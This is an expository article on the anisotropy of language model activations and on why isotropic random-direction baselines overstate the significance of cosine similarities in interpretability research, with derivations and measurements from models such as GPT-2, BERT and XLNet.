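# Anisotropy of language model activations and why isotropic random baselines mislead

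## Activations, directions and the random baseline

Anisotropy of language model activations is the uneven spread of the vectors that a language model computes as it processes text. It is studied mostly in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in that field treat the vectors as points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and many of their claims are about directions in that space. They might claim, for example, that one direction corresponds to happiness, that two directions are related, or that pushing activations along a direction makes the model write more formally. To decide whether such a claim is surprising, they often compare the direction with random ones. The random directions usually favour no part of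 the space, while real activations favour some parts, sometimes heavily, so the comparison can make a result look like a discovery when it only reflects the uneven spread of the activations.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes one vector for each token, called an activation. The model's design fixes the number of entries in this vector, written $d$. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) compared BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all with $d = 768$. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists $d$ as 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and 16,384 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

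All of these are transformers. A transformer layer does not overwrite the vector it receives; it computes an update and adds it on. In the notation of *CircuitSteer* (2026),

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l),$$

where $h_l$ is the activation entering layer $l$ and $F_l$ stands for the layer's two parts, attention (which brings in information from other tokens) and a feed-forward network. The running total is the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel that the model's components share, since each one takes the stream as input and adds its result back. Because every layer works in the same $d$ coordinates, researchers can follow one direction across layers. They can also add a vector of their own and let the remaining layers process the sum. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the activation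 into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

### Directions and clouds of points

When $d = 2$, an activation is an arrow in the plane from the origin to a point. Its direction is what remains when we ignore its length. We usually represent the direction by dividing the arrow by its length, which gives a point on the circle of radius one. For example, the arrows $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ both have direction $(0.6, 0.8)$.

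Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree. It is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles, −1 for opposite arrows. Timkey and van Schijndel write it as a sum over coordinates,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

and in this form a weakness is easy to see. Take $(10, 1, -1)$ and $(10, -1, 1)$ in three dimensions. They are exact opposites in their second and third coordinates, and yet their cosine is 0.96, because the first coordinate swamps the other two.

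A large sample of activations forms a cloud of points centred on the mean $\mu$. If the cloud is far from the origin relative to its width, the vectors from the origin to the points all have roughly the same direction as $\mu$, so they have high cosines with one another. This happens even if the cloud is round.

The covariance matrix describes the cloud's shape, leaving its position aside:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\big].$$

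The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any direction $v$ of length one, $v^\top \Sigma v$ is the variance of the cloud of activations along $v$. A cigar-shaped cloud in three dimensions has one natural axis along the cigar and two across it. These axes are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the cloud has the same variance in every direction and $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

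An isotropic cloud of activations is a ball centred on the origin. Anisotropy is any departure from that, whether the cloud is off-centre, stretched, or both. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which concerns tests for social bias in word vectors, states that the covariance should be roughly proportional to the identity matrix for cosine similarity to be trusted, because otherwise the high-variance directions dominate the result.

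Many of the directions researchers study are contrastive, meaning that each is the difference between the mean activations of two sets of prompts that differ in one concept. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad" through a model and averaged the differences in activation within each pair. Such a vector $v$ becomes a steering vector when someone adds it to the model's activation $h$ while the model is writing, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

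Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide directions without anyone choosing a concept in advance. An SAE is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. For GPT-2, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses SAEs whose dictionaries hold about 32,000 directions for a 768-dimensional stream, with 32 active at a time. That many directions can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, so some pairs must have nonzero cosines, and we need a way to judge how large a cosine must be to be meaningful.

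### The isotropic null

A null distribution consists of the values a statistic takes when the effect under test is absent. The less often it produces a value as large as the observed one, the stronger the evidence for the effect. For example, *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) draws $B$ null directions, counts those that score at least as high as the observed direction, adds one, and divides by $B+1$ to get a p-value. With 320 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, or about 0.003.

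The null depends entirely on where the draws come from. In an isotropic null they come from a Gaussian with identity covariance: a program generates $d$ independent standard normal numbers and divides the resulting vector by its length,

$$v = \frac{z}{\|z\|}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d).$$

The normal distribution makes every direction equally likely because the joint density of the coordinates, which is proportional to $e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$, depends only on the length of $z$. In two dimensions, coordinates drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 would fill a square, so directions towards its corners would come up too often.

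How large is the cosine between two such directions? Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, gives a short derivation. Rotate the coordinates until the first direction lies along the first axis, $u = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$. The cosine is then just $v_1$, the first coordinate of the second direction. The squared coordinates of $v$ add up to one and no coordinate has a claim to a larger share than the rest, so each squared coordinate averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so $v_1$ itself averages zero. Its standard deviation is therefore

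$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

(Full rotational symmetry is more than the result needs. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) reaches the same variance for any distribution of unit vectors that stays the same when coordinates swap places or change sign.)

For $d = 768$ the rule gives 0.036, and for $d = 4{,}096$ it gives 0.016, which correspond to angles about 2 degrees and 0.9 degrees either side of perpendicular. Everyday intuition is a poor guide here because in three dimensions the cosine of a random pair is spread evenly from −1 to 1, as *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) points out. Cai, Fan and Jiang derived the full distribution in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013). The angle $\theta$ has a density proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$, which concentrates around 90 degrees as $d$ grows. After rescaling, the distribution is very close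 to normal from about five dimensions upwards, so for isotropic directions it is quite safe to read a cosine as a number of standard deviations.

A cosine that would be surprising for a single random pair can be ordinary for the closest pair found by searching many. By a formula that Cai and colleagues derived, the closest two among 1,000 isotropic directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.07. That is between four and five standard deviations from zero, even though none of the directions are related.

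The $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule holds for any direction $u$, provided the other direction is isotropic, because the rotation in the derivation works from any starting direction. The isotropic null therefore depends only on $d$, not on the activations of the model under study. It is 0.016 for a trained model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, for the same model before training, and for any other data with 4,096 columns.

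### A cosine of 0.15

Suppose two directions from a 1,000-dimensional model have a cosine of 0.15. Cosines between random isotropic directions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.032$, so 0.15 is nearly five standard deviations from zero. Only about two in a million isotropic pairs have a cosine that far from zero, so by this baseline the two directions are obviously related.

Now suppose that the model's activations vary in only 40 of the 1,000 dimensions, equally in each, and that both directions come from those activations. Two unrelated directions of this sort are random vectors in a 40-dimensional space, whatever the nominal width of the model. Their cosines have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.158$, and roughly one unrelated pair in three lies at least as far from zero as 0.15. The observed cosine has not changed, and neither has $d$. (Real variances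 tail off gradually instead of stopping dead at the fortieth dimension, and the chance level then depends on all of the eigenvalues.)

An offset can also make the isotropic baseline misleading, even without any stretching. If the spread around the mean is the same in every direction but the mean accounts for 15% of the average squared length of an activation, then the cosines between unrelated activations centre on about 0.15 instead of zero. A cosine of 0.15 and the dimension $d$ are therefore not enough to determine whether the two directions are related.

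An isotropic baseline would also mislead in Kopteva's data, but for a different reason. She measured the angles between three average text embeddings, for newer, middling and older posts on a social platform for AI agents, after subtracting the overall average from each. The angles clustered near 120 degrees. The subtraction had made the three vectors very nearly sum to zero, and three vectors of equal length that sum to zero are always 120 degrees apart. Isotropic directions in her 384-dimensional space are 90 degrees apart, give or take about 3, so the pattern is roughly ten standard deviations from that baseline. Kopteva gave it no weight as evidence because the subtraction explained it.

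### Where researchers use random directions

The most direct use of the isotropic baseline is to judge whether two directions are similar. Zeng and colleagues extracted contrastive directions for the same concepts from text and from images, in models that generate both, and tested whether the text and image directions align. In UniAR, a model with $d = 4{,}096$, the two directions for "peaceful versus chaotic" have a cosine of 0.14 in the middle layers. This is about 9 standard deviations above zero under the isotropic baseline, which has a standard deviation of 0.016, but two random text activations from the same layers have an average cosine of 0.75.

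The 0.14 should not be compared with the 0.75 either. Zeng and colleagues note that a contrastive direction is a difference of two means, so any constant offset cancels out of it. Unequal variances can still affect the cosine, however, and the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule ignores them. Three other concepts, size, depth and left-versus-right, failed to align. Their cosines in the same layers are all within 0.03 of zero, so any unevenness in UniAR's variances does not push every pair up to 0.14. But three concepts are a small sample of unrelated directions, and "9 standard deviations" still measures only the distance from isotropic chance.

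Other studies use the same kind of random baseline in different forms. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares the cosines between the weights of linear probes (simple models that predict a property from an activation) with a band of ±0.036 for random pairs in a little over 8,000 dimensions. It treats probes with cosines inside the band as effectively uncorrelated. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses a baseline for whole subspaces, an angle of 88.7 degrees obtained from Gaussian draws in about 4,000 dimensions.

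Random directions also serve as a baseline for judging the effect of a perturbation. A researcher changes an activation slightly, runs the rest of the model, and measures how far the output probabilities move. Timkey and van Schijndel ran a similar test without random directions. They set single coordinates to zero and recorded the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. A random baseline shows whether a step along a chosen direction matters more than a step of equal length along an arbitrary one. An isotropic step spreads its squared length about evenly over all $d$ dimensions, including any in which real activations hardly vary.

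The remaining use of random directions is to judge a steering vector. Almost any sufficiently large vector will change what a model writes, so a change in behaviour alone does not show that the vector carries the intended concept. Zeng and colleagues steered UniAR with a direction for camera height and had it complete a sentence about where a shot was taken from. The direction shifted the choice of word by 4.50 nats (a logarithmic unit of relative probability), while eight random directions of the same size shifted it by −0.17 ± 0.59. The gap is wide, but by the counting rule above, eight random directions cannot give a p-value below 1/9.

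According to Luo and colleagues, comparison with isotropic random directions of the same length is the standard evidence that a steering effect is specific to its concept. They also measured the cosines between such random directions and a steering vector in Qwen3-14B. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014, as the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule predicts for a space of roughly 5,000 dimensions. The control therefore compares the steering vector only with directions almost perpendicular to it.

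## Theory: chance similarity when the spread is uneven

The isotropic null gives the chance level of a cosine from $d$ alone. To get a chance level for real activations we need a description of how they spread. The simplest one that allows both an offset and unequal variances is

$$x = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d).$$

We can generate a vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ by drawing $d$ independent standard normal numbers, stretching them so that their covariance becomes $\Sigma$, and adding $\mu$. Points of equal probability density lie on ellipsoids centred on $\mu$, so we call this the elliptical model. With $\mu = 0$ and $\Sigma = I_d$, it reduces to the isotropic null. Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023), in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*, derived approximate formulas for the mean and variance of the cosine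 in this setting. Their intended use was comparing drugs by the cosine between measured cell responses, but the algebra doesn't depend on where the vectors come from.

Here, two activations $x$ and $y$ are unrelated if they are independent draws from the model. An offset and unequal variances change the cosine between such draws in different ways, so it is easiest to consider the offset separately.

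### The offset

Write $x = \mu + a$ and $y = \mu + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent, have mean zero and have covariance $\Sigma$. Then

$$x \cdot y = \|\mu\|^2 + \mu \cdot a + \mu \cdot b + a \cdot b.$$

The last three terms average zero, so the average dot product is $\|\mu\|^2$. The squared length of each activation averages $\|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of all the variances. As long as no single direction holds too much of the variance, lengths in a high-dimensional space don't vary much from draw to draw, and we can simply divide one average by the other:

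$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(x,y)] \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma}.$$

The expected cosine of two unrelated activations is therefore the offset's share of the average squared length. If the offset accounts for half of it, unrelated activations have a cosine of about 0.5, regardless of the model's width. The isotropic null narrows as $d$ grows, so its error, measured in standard deviations, is larger in wider models. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero.

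Text embeddings show a similar effect. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models all give much the same answers, which rested partly on high cosines between embeddings of the answers. The median cosine was about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Of these same-prompt pairs, 20–32% exceeded 0.8, the original claim's threshold for convergence. A shared prompt acts like an offset common to all its answers, and a baseline of unrelated prompts leaves that offset out.

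Smith and colleagues also give the variance of the cosine around its expected value:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\cos) \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 2\,\mu^\top \Sigma \mu}{(\|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}.$$

The formula again treats lengths as constant, which is less accurate when the activations have an offset $\mu$. An activation that extends further along $\mu$ has a larger dot product with the others, but it is also longer, and the two effects partly cancel in the cosine. The formula leaves out this cancellation, so it overestimates the standard deviation of the cosine, by about 30% for a round cloud whose offset accounts for half the squared length. The approximation barely affects the expected cosine.

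### Unequal variances after centering

Subtracting $\mu$ from every activation makes the expected cosine of an unrelated pair zero, as in the isotropic case, but the typical size of a chance cosine does not become $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Rotate the coordinates so that they lie along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. The dot product is $a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i$. Each term has mean zero and variance $\lambda_i^2$, since $a_i$ and $b_i$ are independent and each has variance $\lambda_i$. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

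$$\operatorname{Var}(a \cdot b) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2.$$

The product of the two lengths is about $\sum_i \lambda_i$. Dividing the standard deviation of the dot product by this gives the typical size of a chance cosine:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

PR is the participation ratio. It equals $d$ if all the variances are the same, and then we are back to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

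At the other extreme, PR is 1 if a single direction holds all the variance. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR is exactly $k$, which is why 40 active dimensions out of 1,000 gave a chance level of $1/\sqrt{40}$ earlier. Multiplying every variance by the same number leaves PR unchanged, so it measures how many directions the cloud uses, not how wide it is. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues embedded metaphors about twelve topics, and within each model the metaphors about time were the most tightly bunched. Yet time had the highest participation ratio, because its small scatter was spread across many directions.

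Smith and colleagues show that the variance of the cosine is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. So $1/\sqrt{d}$ is the lowest possible chance level for two centered draws from the same cloud. Using it in place of $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ can only make a similarity look more significant than it is.

### An example in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose $d = 1{,}000$, one direction has variance 100, and the other 999 have variance 1. The sum of the variances is 1,099 and the sum of their squares is 10,999, so

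$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1{,}099^2}{10{,}999} \approx 110, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}} \approx 0.095.$$

The isotropic rule gives a standard deviation of 0.032. A cosine of 0.15 is therefore 4.7 standard deviations from zero by the isotropic rule, but 1.6 by the corrected one. The large direction holds 9% of the total variance but contributes 91% of the sum of squared variances, which sets the chance level. A cloud whose variance shares look fairly even can therefore have a chance level three times the isotropic one.

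Before centering, an offset of length about 14 is enough to make 0.15 the average cosine for this cloud, since $\|\mu\|^2 = 194$ gives $194/(194 + 1{,}099) = 0.15$. That length is not much more than the standard deviation of 10 along the cloud's longest axis.

The difference also affects thresholds. Zeng and colleagues call a cosine above baseline if it exceeds $2/\sqrt{d}$, which about 2% of isotropic pairs do. In our example the threshold is 0.063, and we find by numerical integration that about 18% of unrelated pairs from the centered cloud exceed it. This figure comes from our invented cloud, not their models, but it illustrates how many false positives one modestly large direction can cause.

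The rule extends roughly to subspaces. If we project a random draw onto the span of $k$ unrelated directions from the same cloud, the projection is typically $\sqrt{k/\mathrm{PR}}$ times as long as the draw. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, used this as a rough check on a three-dimensional subspace in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at a token position with a participation ratio of 14.7. The formula gives $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$. Random directions drawn from the estimated covariance had a 95th percentile of 0.557, about what we would expect if the typical value is 0.45. An isotropic cloud with $d = 4{,}096$ would give $\sqrt{3/d} = 0.027$.

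### Heavy tails and dominant directions

We can safely read isotropic cosines as numbers of standard deviations, but not cosines from the stretched cloud.

In the 1,000-dimensional example, most of the variation in the dot product comes from one term, $a_1 b_1$. This term is the product of two normal variables, so it is often close to zero and occasionally very large. Its distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. A normal distribution with standard deviation 0.095 would put 12% of unrelated pairs at least 0.15 from zero. Numerical integration gives about 8%, so the normal estimate is slightly too high at this threshold. At 0.30 the normal estimate is too low, at one pair in 600, while the model produces about one in 200.

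Substituting PR for $d$ in the exact isotropic distribution of the cosine, given in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), doesn't improve the estimate. With 110 dimensions, the chance of a cosine beyond 0.30 comes out at about one in 700, further from the truth than the normal approximation. The isotropic distribution describes a cloud with 110 equal directions, while the actual cloud has the same participation ratio but consists of one large direction and 999 small ones.

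So the participation ratio is good for judging the size of a chance cosine, but a p-value should come from many sampled draws, and more are needed the further the observed cosine is into the tail. *Gamma Mixture Modeling for Cosine Similarity in Small Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that permutation tests, which build the null by reshuffling data, need a large dataset to describe the tail accurately. It proposes fitting a smooth distribution to the cosines instead, which needs less data.

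The $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ rule becomes inaccurate when one direction dominates, because we derived it by treating the lengths of $a$ and $b$ as constant. Under the elliptical model, the squared length of a centered activation has a variance of $2/\mathrm{PR}$ times its squared mean, so lengths are nearly constant only if PR is large. In our example, PR is 110 and the rule gives a standard deviation of 0.095. The exact value is 0.085, because draws with a large $a_1$ are also longer than average, which reduces the size of their cosines. A cosine of 0.15 is therefore 1.8 standard deviations from zero. If one direction holds half the variance and the rest is spread over very many dimensions, PR is 4 and the rule gives 0.5, while the exact value is 0.34.

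When one direction holds nearly all the variance, unrelated draws are almost parallel or almost opposite. Nearly every cosine is then close to 1 or −1, so standard deviations mean very little. Reblitz-Richardson encountered this in Qwen2.5-7B activations with a participation ratio of 1.0, where the 95th percentile of the cosine between covariance-matched random directions was 0.995. No realistic similarity could have exceeded that threshold, so failing the test was uninformative.

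### The chance level for one particular direction

The $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ rule averages over pairs of random draws. Often one of the two directions is fixed, such as a probe or a steering vector, and we want to know how large its cosine with a random direction would be. Let $v$ be the fixed direction, with length one, and let $a = \Sigma^{1/2}z$ be the draw that we scale to get a covariance-matched direction. The dot product $v \cdot a$ has mean zero and variance $v^\top \Sigma v$, and the squared length of $a$ averages $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. Therefore

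$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2(v, a)] \approx \frac{v^\top \Sigma v}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}.$$

This is the share of the total variance that lies along $v$. Its square root is the typical size of a chance cosine for that $v$, and it varies a great deal from one $v$ to another. For the 1,000-dimensional example:

| Comparison | Typical chance cosine | 0.15 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Two isotropic directions | 0.032 | 4.7 |
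| Two covariance-matched directions | 0.095 | 1.6 |
| High-variance axis and a covariance-matched direction | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Any low-variance axis and a covariance-matched direction | 0.030 | 5.0 |

If $v$ is also a covariance-matched draw, averaging the formula over $v$ gives $1/\mathrm{PR}$ again. An isotropic $v$ gives $1/d$ for any $\Sigma$, by the rotation argument, so the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule fails when both directions follow the data's covariance. Directions computed from activations usually do so to some extent. In the example, a cosine of only 0.3 between $v$ and the high-variance axis raises the chance level from 0.03 to 0.095.

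Isotropic sampling also rarely finds directions like the high-variance axis. In the example, the axis has a chance level of 0.30, but fewer than three in 1,000 isotropic directions have one above 0.042. A researcher who drew a few hundred isotropic directions to learn the cloud's shape would conclude that it was nearly round.

How much the share of variance differs among isotropic directions depends on the participation ratio again. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, needed this result for a different matrix. They were studying when, during training, a model's prediction loss is most sensitive to the directions that encode a concept such as part of speech. Their matrix $G$ averages the outer products of the loss gradients with respect to the activations, so $u^\top G u$ measures the sensitivity of the loss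 along a direction $u$. They divide this by its average over all directions and call the result the gain $g(u)$. For an isotropic $u$ the mean gain is 1, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(g) = \frac{2d}{d+2}\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}(G)} - \frac{1}{d}\right),$$

which is close to $2/\mathrm{PR}(G)$ when PR is much smaller than $d$.

In Pythia-410M, where $d = 1{,}024$, the median participation ratio of $G$ is about 85. The gain of a random direction therefore has a standard deviation of about 15%. On the logarithmic scale that Wang and colleagues use, this is 0.21 bits for a single direction. Averaging over the 15 directions of their part-of-speech probe lowers it to about 0.05 bits. They used these figures to explain why their curves for one-direction probes fluctuated more than the others, and they also checked them against data. Control probes, which they trained on random labels with different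 seeds, varied by about 0.8 times the predicted amount. (Probes trained on the real labels varied by only 0.1 times that amount, because they converged on nearly the same directions each time.)

If $G$ were equally sensitive to all directions, each would have a gain of exactly 1 and there would be no noise. Uneven sensitivity lets the gain of a single direction stray from the average over isotropic directions, but doesn't change that average. The figure of 85 describes loss gradients, not the participation ratio of Pythia's activations.

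### Random differences and how many to average

Contrastive directions are averages of differences between activations, so it is natural to compare them with averages of random differences. Pair up unrelated activations and subtract one from the other. The mean cancels, and each difference $x - y$ has mean zero and covariance $2\Sigma$. The average of $n$ independent differences has covariance

$$\frac{2\Sigma}{n}.$$

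Averaging therefore shortens the vector by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ without changing the shape of its distribution. Scaling it to length one removes the factor $2/n$, so an average of 1,000 random differences has the same distribution of directions as a single difference, and both are covariance-matched directions. If real activations are not quite normal, the average of many differences will be closer to normal than one difference is, but its covariance still has the shape of $\Sigma$. Adding more pairs therefore does not make the average isotropic, and two independent averages have a typical chance cosine of $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ however many pairs go into each.

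A real effect behaves differently. Suppose every difference contains the same shift $\delta$ plus noise, and let $T$ be the total variance of a single difference. The shift survives averaging and the noise shrinks. The offset formula then applies with $\delta$ in place of $\mu$, and two estimates from separate sets of $n$ pairs have an expected cosine of about

$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2 + T/n},$$

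which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If $\delta$ is zero it stays at zero.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of convergence. For each of several behaviours, it computed a steering vector from 500 pairs of activations and compared it with vectors from random subsets of those pairs. For most datasets the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs, the expected cosine is above zero even with no effect at all. In that case, the average of $n$ out of $N$ differences has an expected cosine of about $\sqrt{n/N}$ with the full average, which is 0.45 for 100 pairs and 0.55 for 150. The measured cosines are well above that, so the pairs do have a consistent difference, but it need not be large. A shift with a squared length of only 3 or 4% of $T$ would be enough to produce cosines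 of 0.9 and 0.95. Convergence also doesn't show what the consistent difference is about, since averaging would preserve any regular distinction between the two halves of each pair.

### Contrasts that share a reference set

Researchers often build several contrastive directions against the same set of neutral prompts. Let $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ be the mean activations for two concepts' prompts and $\bar{R}$ the mean for the neutral prompts, so the two directions are $\bar{A} - \bar{R}$ and $\bar{B} - \bar{R}$. Suppose neither concept has any effect, so all three sets are independent samples from the same distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. With $n$ prompts in each set, each sample mean is $\mu$ plus independent noise with total variance $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma / n$.

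The offset $\mu$ cancels in both differences. The noise in $\bar{R}$ doesn't cancel between them, since it enters both with the same sign. In the dot product of the two directions it is the only part with a nonzero average, which is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n$. Each direction contains noise from two sets, so its squared length averages $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n$. The expected cosine is therefore about

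$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma / n}{2 \operatorname{tr}\Sigma / n} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The expected similarity of 0.5 doesn't depend on the number of prompts or the eigenvalues, so neither collecting more prompts of every kind nor having an isotropic cloud would lower it. The eigenvalues affect only the spread around 0.5, which is about $0.75/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, or 0.07 in our 1,000-dimensional example. If we compared 0.5 with the similarity of independent random directions, whether isotropic or covariance-matched, it would look like overwhelming evidence that the two concepts are related.

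A larger reference set reduces the effect. With $n_R$ neutral prompts and $n$ prompts for each concept, the expected cosine is $n/(n + n_R)$. This is 0.09 with ten times as many neutral prompts as prompts per concept, and 0.91 with a tenth as many. Using separate neutral prompts for each direction removes the effect.

Chance similarity matters when splitting two directions into a shared part and a specific part. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) splits two steering vectors this way, each contrasting one ethical framework with a neutral condition. The shared part is half the sum of the two vectors, and the specific part is half their difference. For vectors of equal length with cosine $c$, the shared part has a fraction $(1+c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. If chance alone gives $c = 0.5$, that fraction is three quarters, so two contrasts with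 no effect in them would still appear to have most of their content in common. The paper's test compares how the vectors change the model's scores for each framework, so it doesn't depend on this fraction. It also uses the difference between the two vectors, in which the neutral condition cancels.

Sharing material other than a reference set can also make directions look more similar. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. When every direction used all ten speakers, each pair of directions shared voices. The study then built the directions from separate halves of the speakers and found that about a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions came from the voices. Comparing an emotion with itself across the two halves also provided an upper reference point. "Angry" had a cosine of 0.65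 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise", so the direction was hardly more specific to anger than to surprise. For "sad", the cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than with the most similar other emotion.

### What the formulas need

These results take $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as given, but for a real model they have to be measured. The participation ratio of a 4,096-dimensional stream could be anything from 1 to 4,096, which by the rule puts the chance level anywhere from 0.016 to 1. One measurement per model isn't enough either, because the ratio varies with position. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Reblitz-Richardson found a ratio of 14.7 at the position where the model was about to begin its reply, while the ratio was above 40 at positions inside the request.

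Sample size also limits the estimate. A covariance matrix computed from $n$ activations has at most $n - 1$ nonzero eigenvalues after centering, so its participation ratio can't exceed $n - 1$. Reblitz-Richardson had 64 samples in some sessions, so even an isotropic cloud in thousands of dimensions would have had a measured participation ratio of at most 63.

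## Measurements: the common direction and rogue dimensions in trained models

To use these formulas on a real model, we need its offset and covariance, and researchers have been measuring parts of both since 2018. Nearly all plain language models have a large offset. The cloud around the offset varies much more between models, extending in thousands of directions in some and almost one-dimensional in others, even when the average cosine is the same.

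### From word vectors to activations

Early studies measured word vectors, which represent each word with a single vector regardless of context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2018) found that trained word vectors share a nonzero mean and that a few directions dominate their variation. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which summarises this work, those directions encode how often a word occurs rather than what it means. The shared mean was small by later standards. Timkey and van Schijndel measured the average cosine between random words in two widely used sets of word vectors and found 0.13 in Word2Vec and 0.10 in GloVe.

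In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) studied models that compute a different vector for a word in each context. He defined anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly sampled words, and found it to be high in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In GPT-2's last layer, almost any two words had a cosine close to 1. In the later layers, the cosines between vectors of the same word in different contexts were hardly higher than those between random words. Researchers usually summarize these results by saying that activations occupy a narrow cone.

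In the same year, Gao and colleagues argued in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* that ordinary training produces the effect. They added a penalty on cosine similarity between embeddings to the training objective, and their translation models improved.

Two papers from 2021 refined the description of activations as a cone. In *Too Much in Common*, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu attributed much of the anisotropy to a common shift and found that the vectors were closer to isotropic after subtracting the mean. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Xingyu Cai and colleagues found that the vectors form clusters, each closer to isotropic than the whole set.

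Clusters matter here because a covariance matrix can't show them. Suppose two equally large round clusters in 1,000 dimensions each have variance 1 in every direction, and their centres are 20 apart. The combined cloud has variance 101 along the line between the centres and 1 in every other direction, which is almost exactly the covariance of the stretched cloud in the earlier example. But many draws from the elliptical model fall midway between the centres, where there are no activations.

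### How few coordinates carry the cosine

A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so we can also split an average cosine into one contribution per coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for every layer of four transformers. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia through each model in sequences of 128, drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens, and averaged each coordinate's term, $u_i v_i / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, over the pairs. If the offset were spread evenly, each of the 768 coordinates would supply about 0.13% of the average cosine. The actual shares were nothing like that:

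| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 11 | 0.70 | 67% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |

For independent draws, $u_i v_i$ averages $\mu_i^2$, so this split picks out coordinates whose mean is far from zero. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to about 460.

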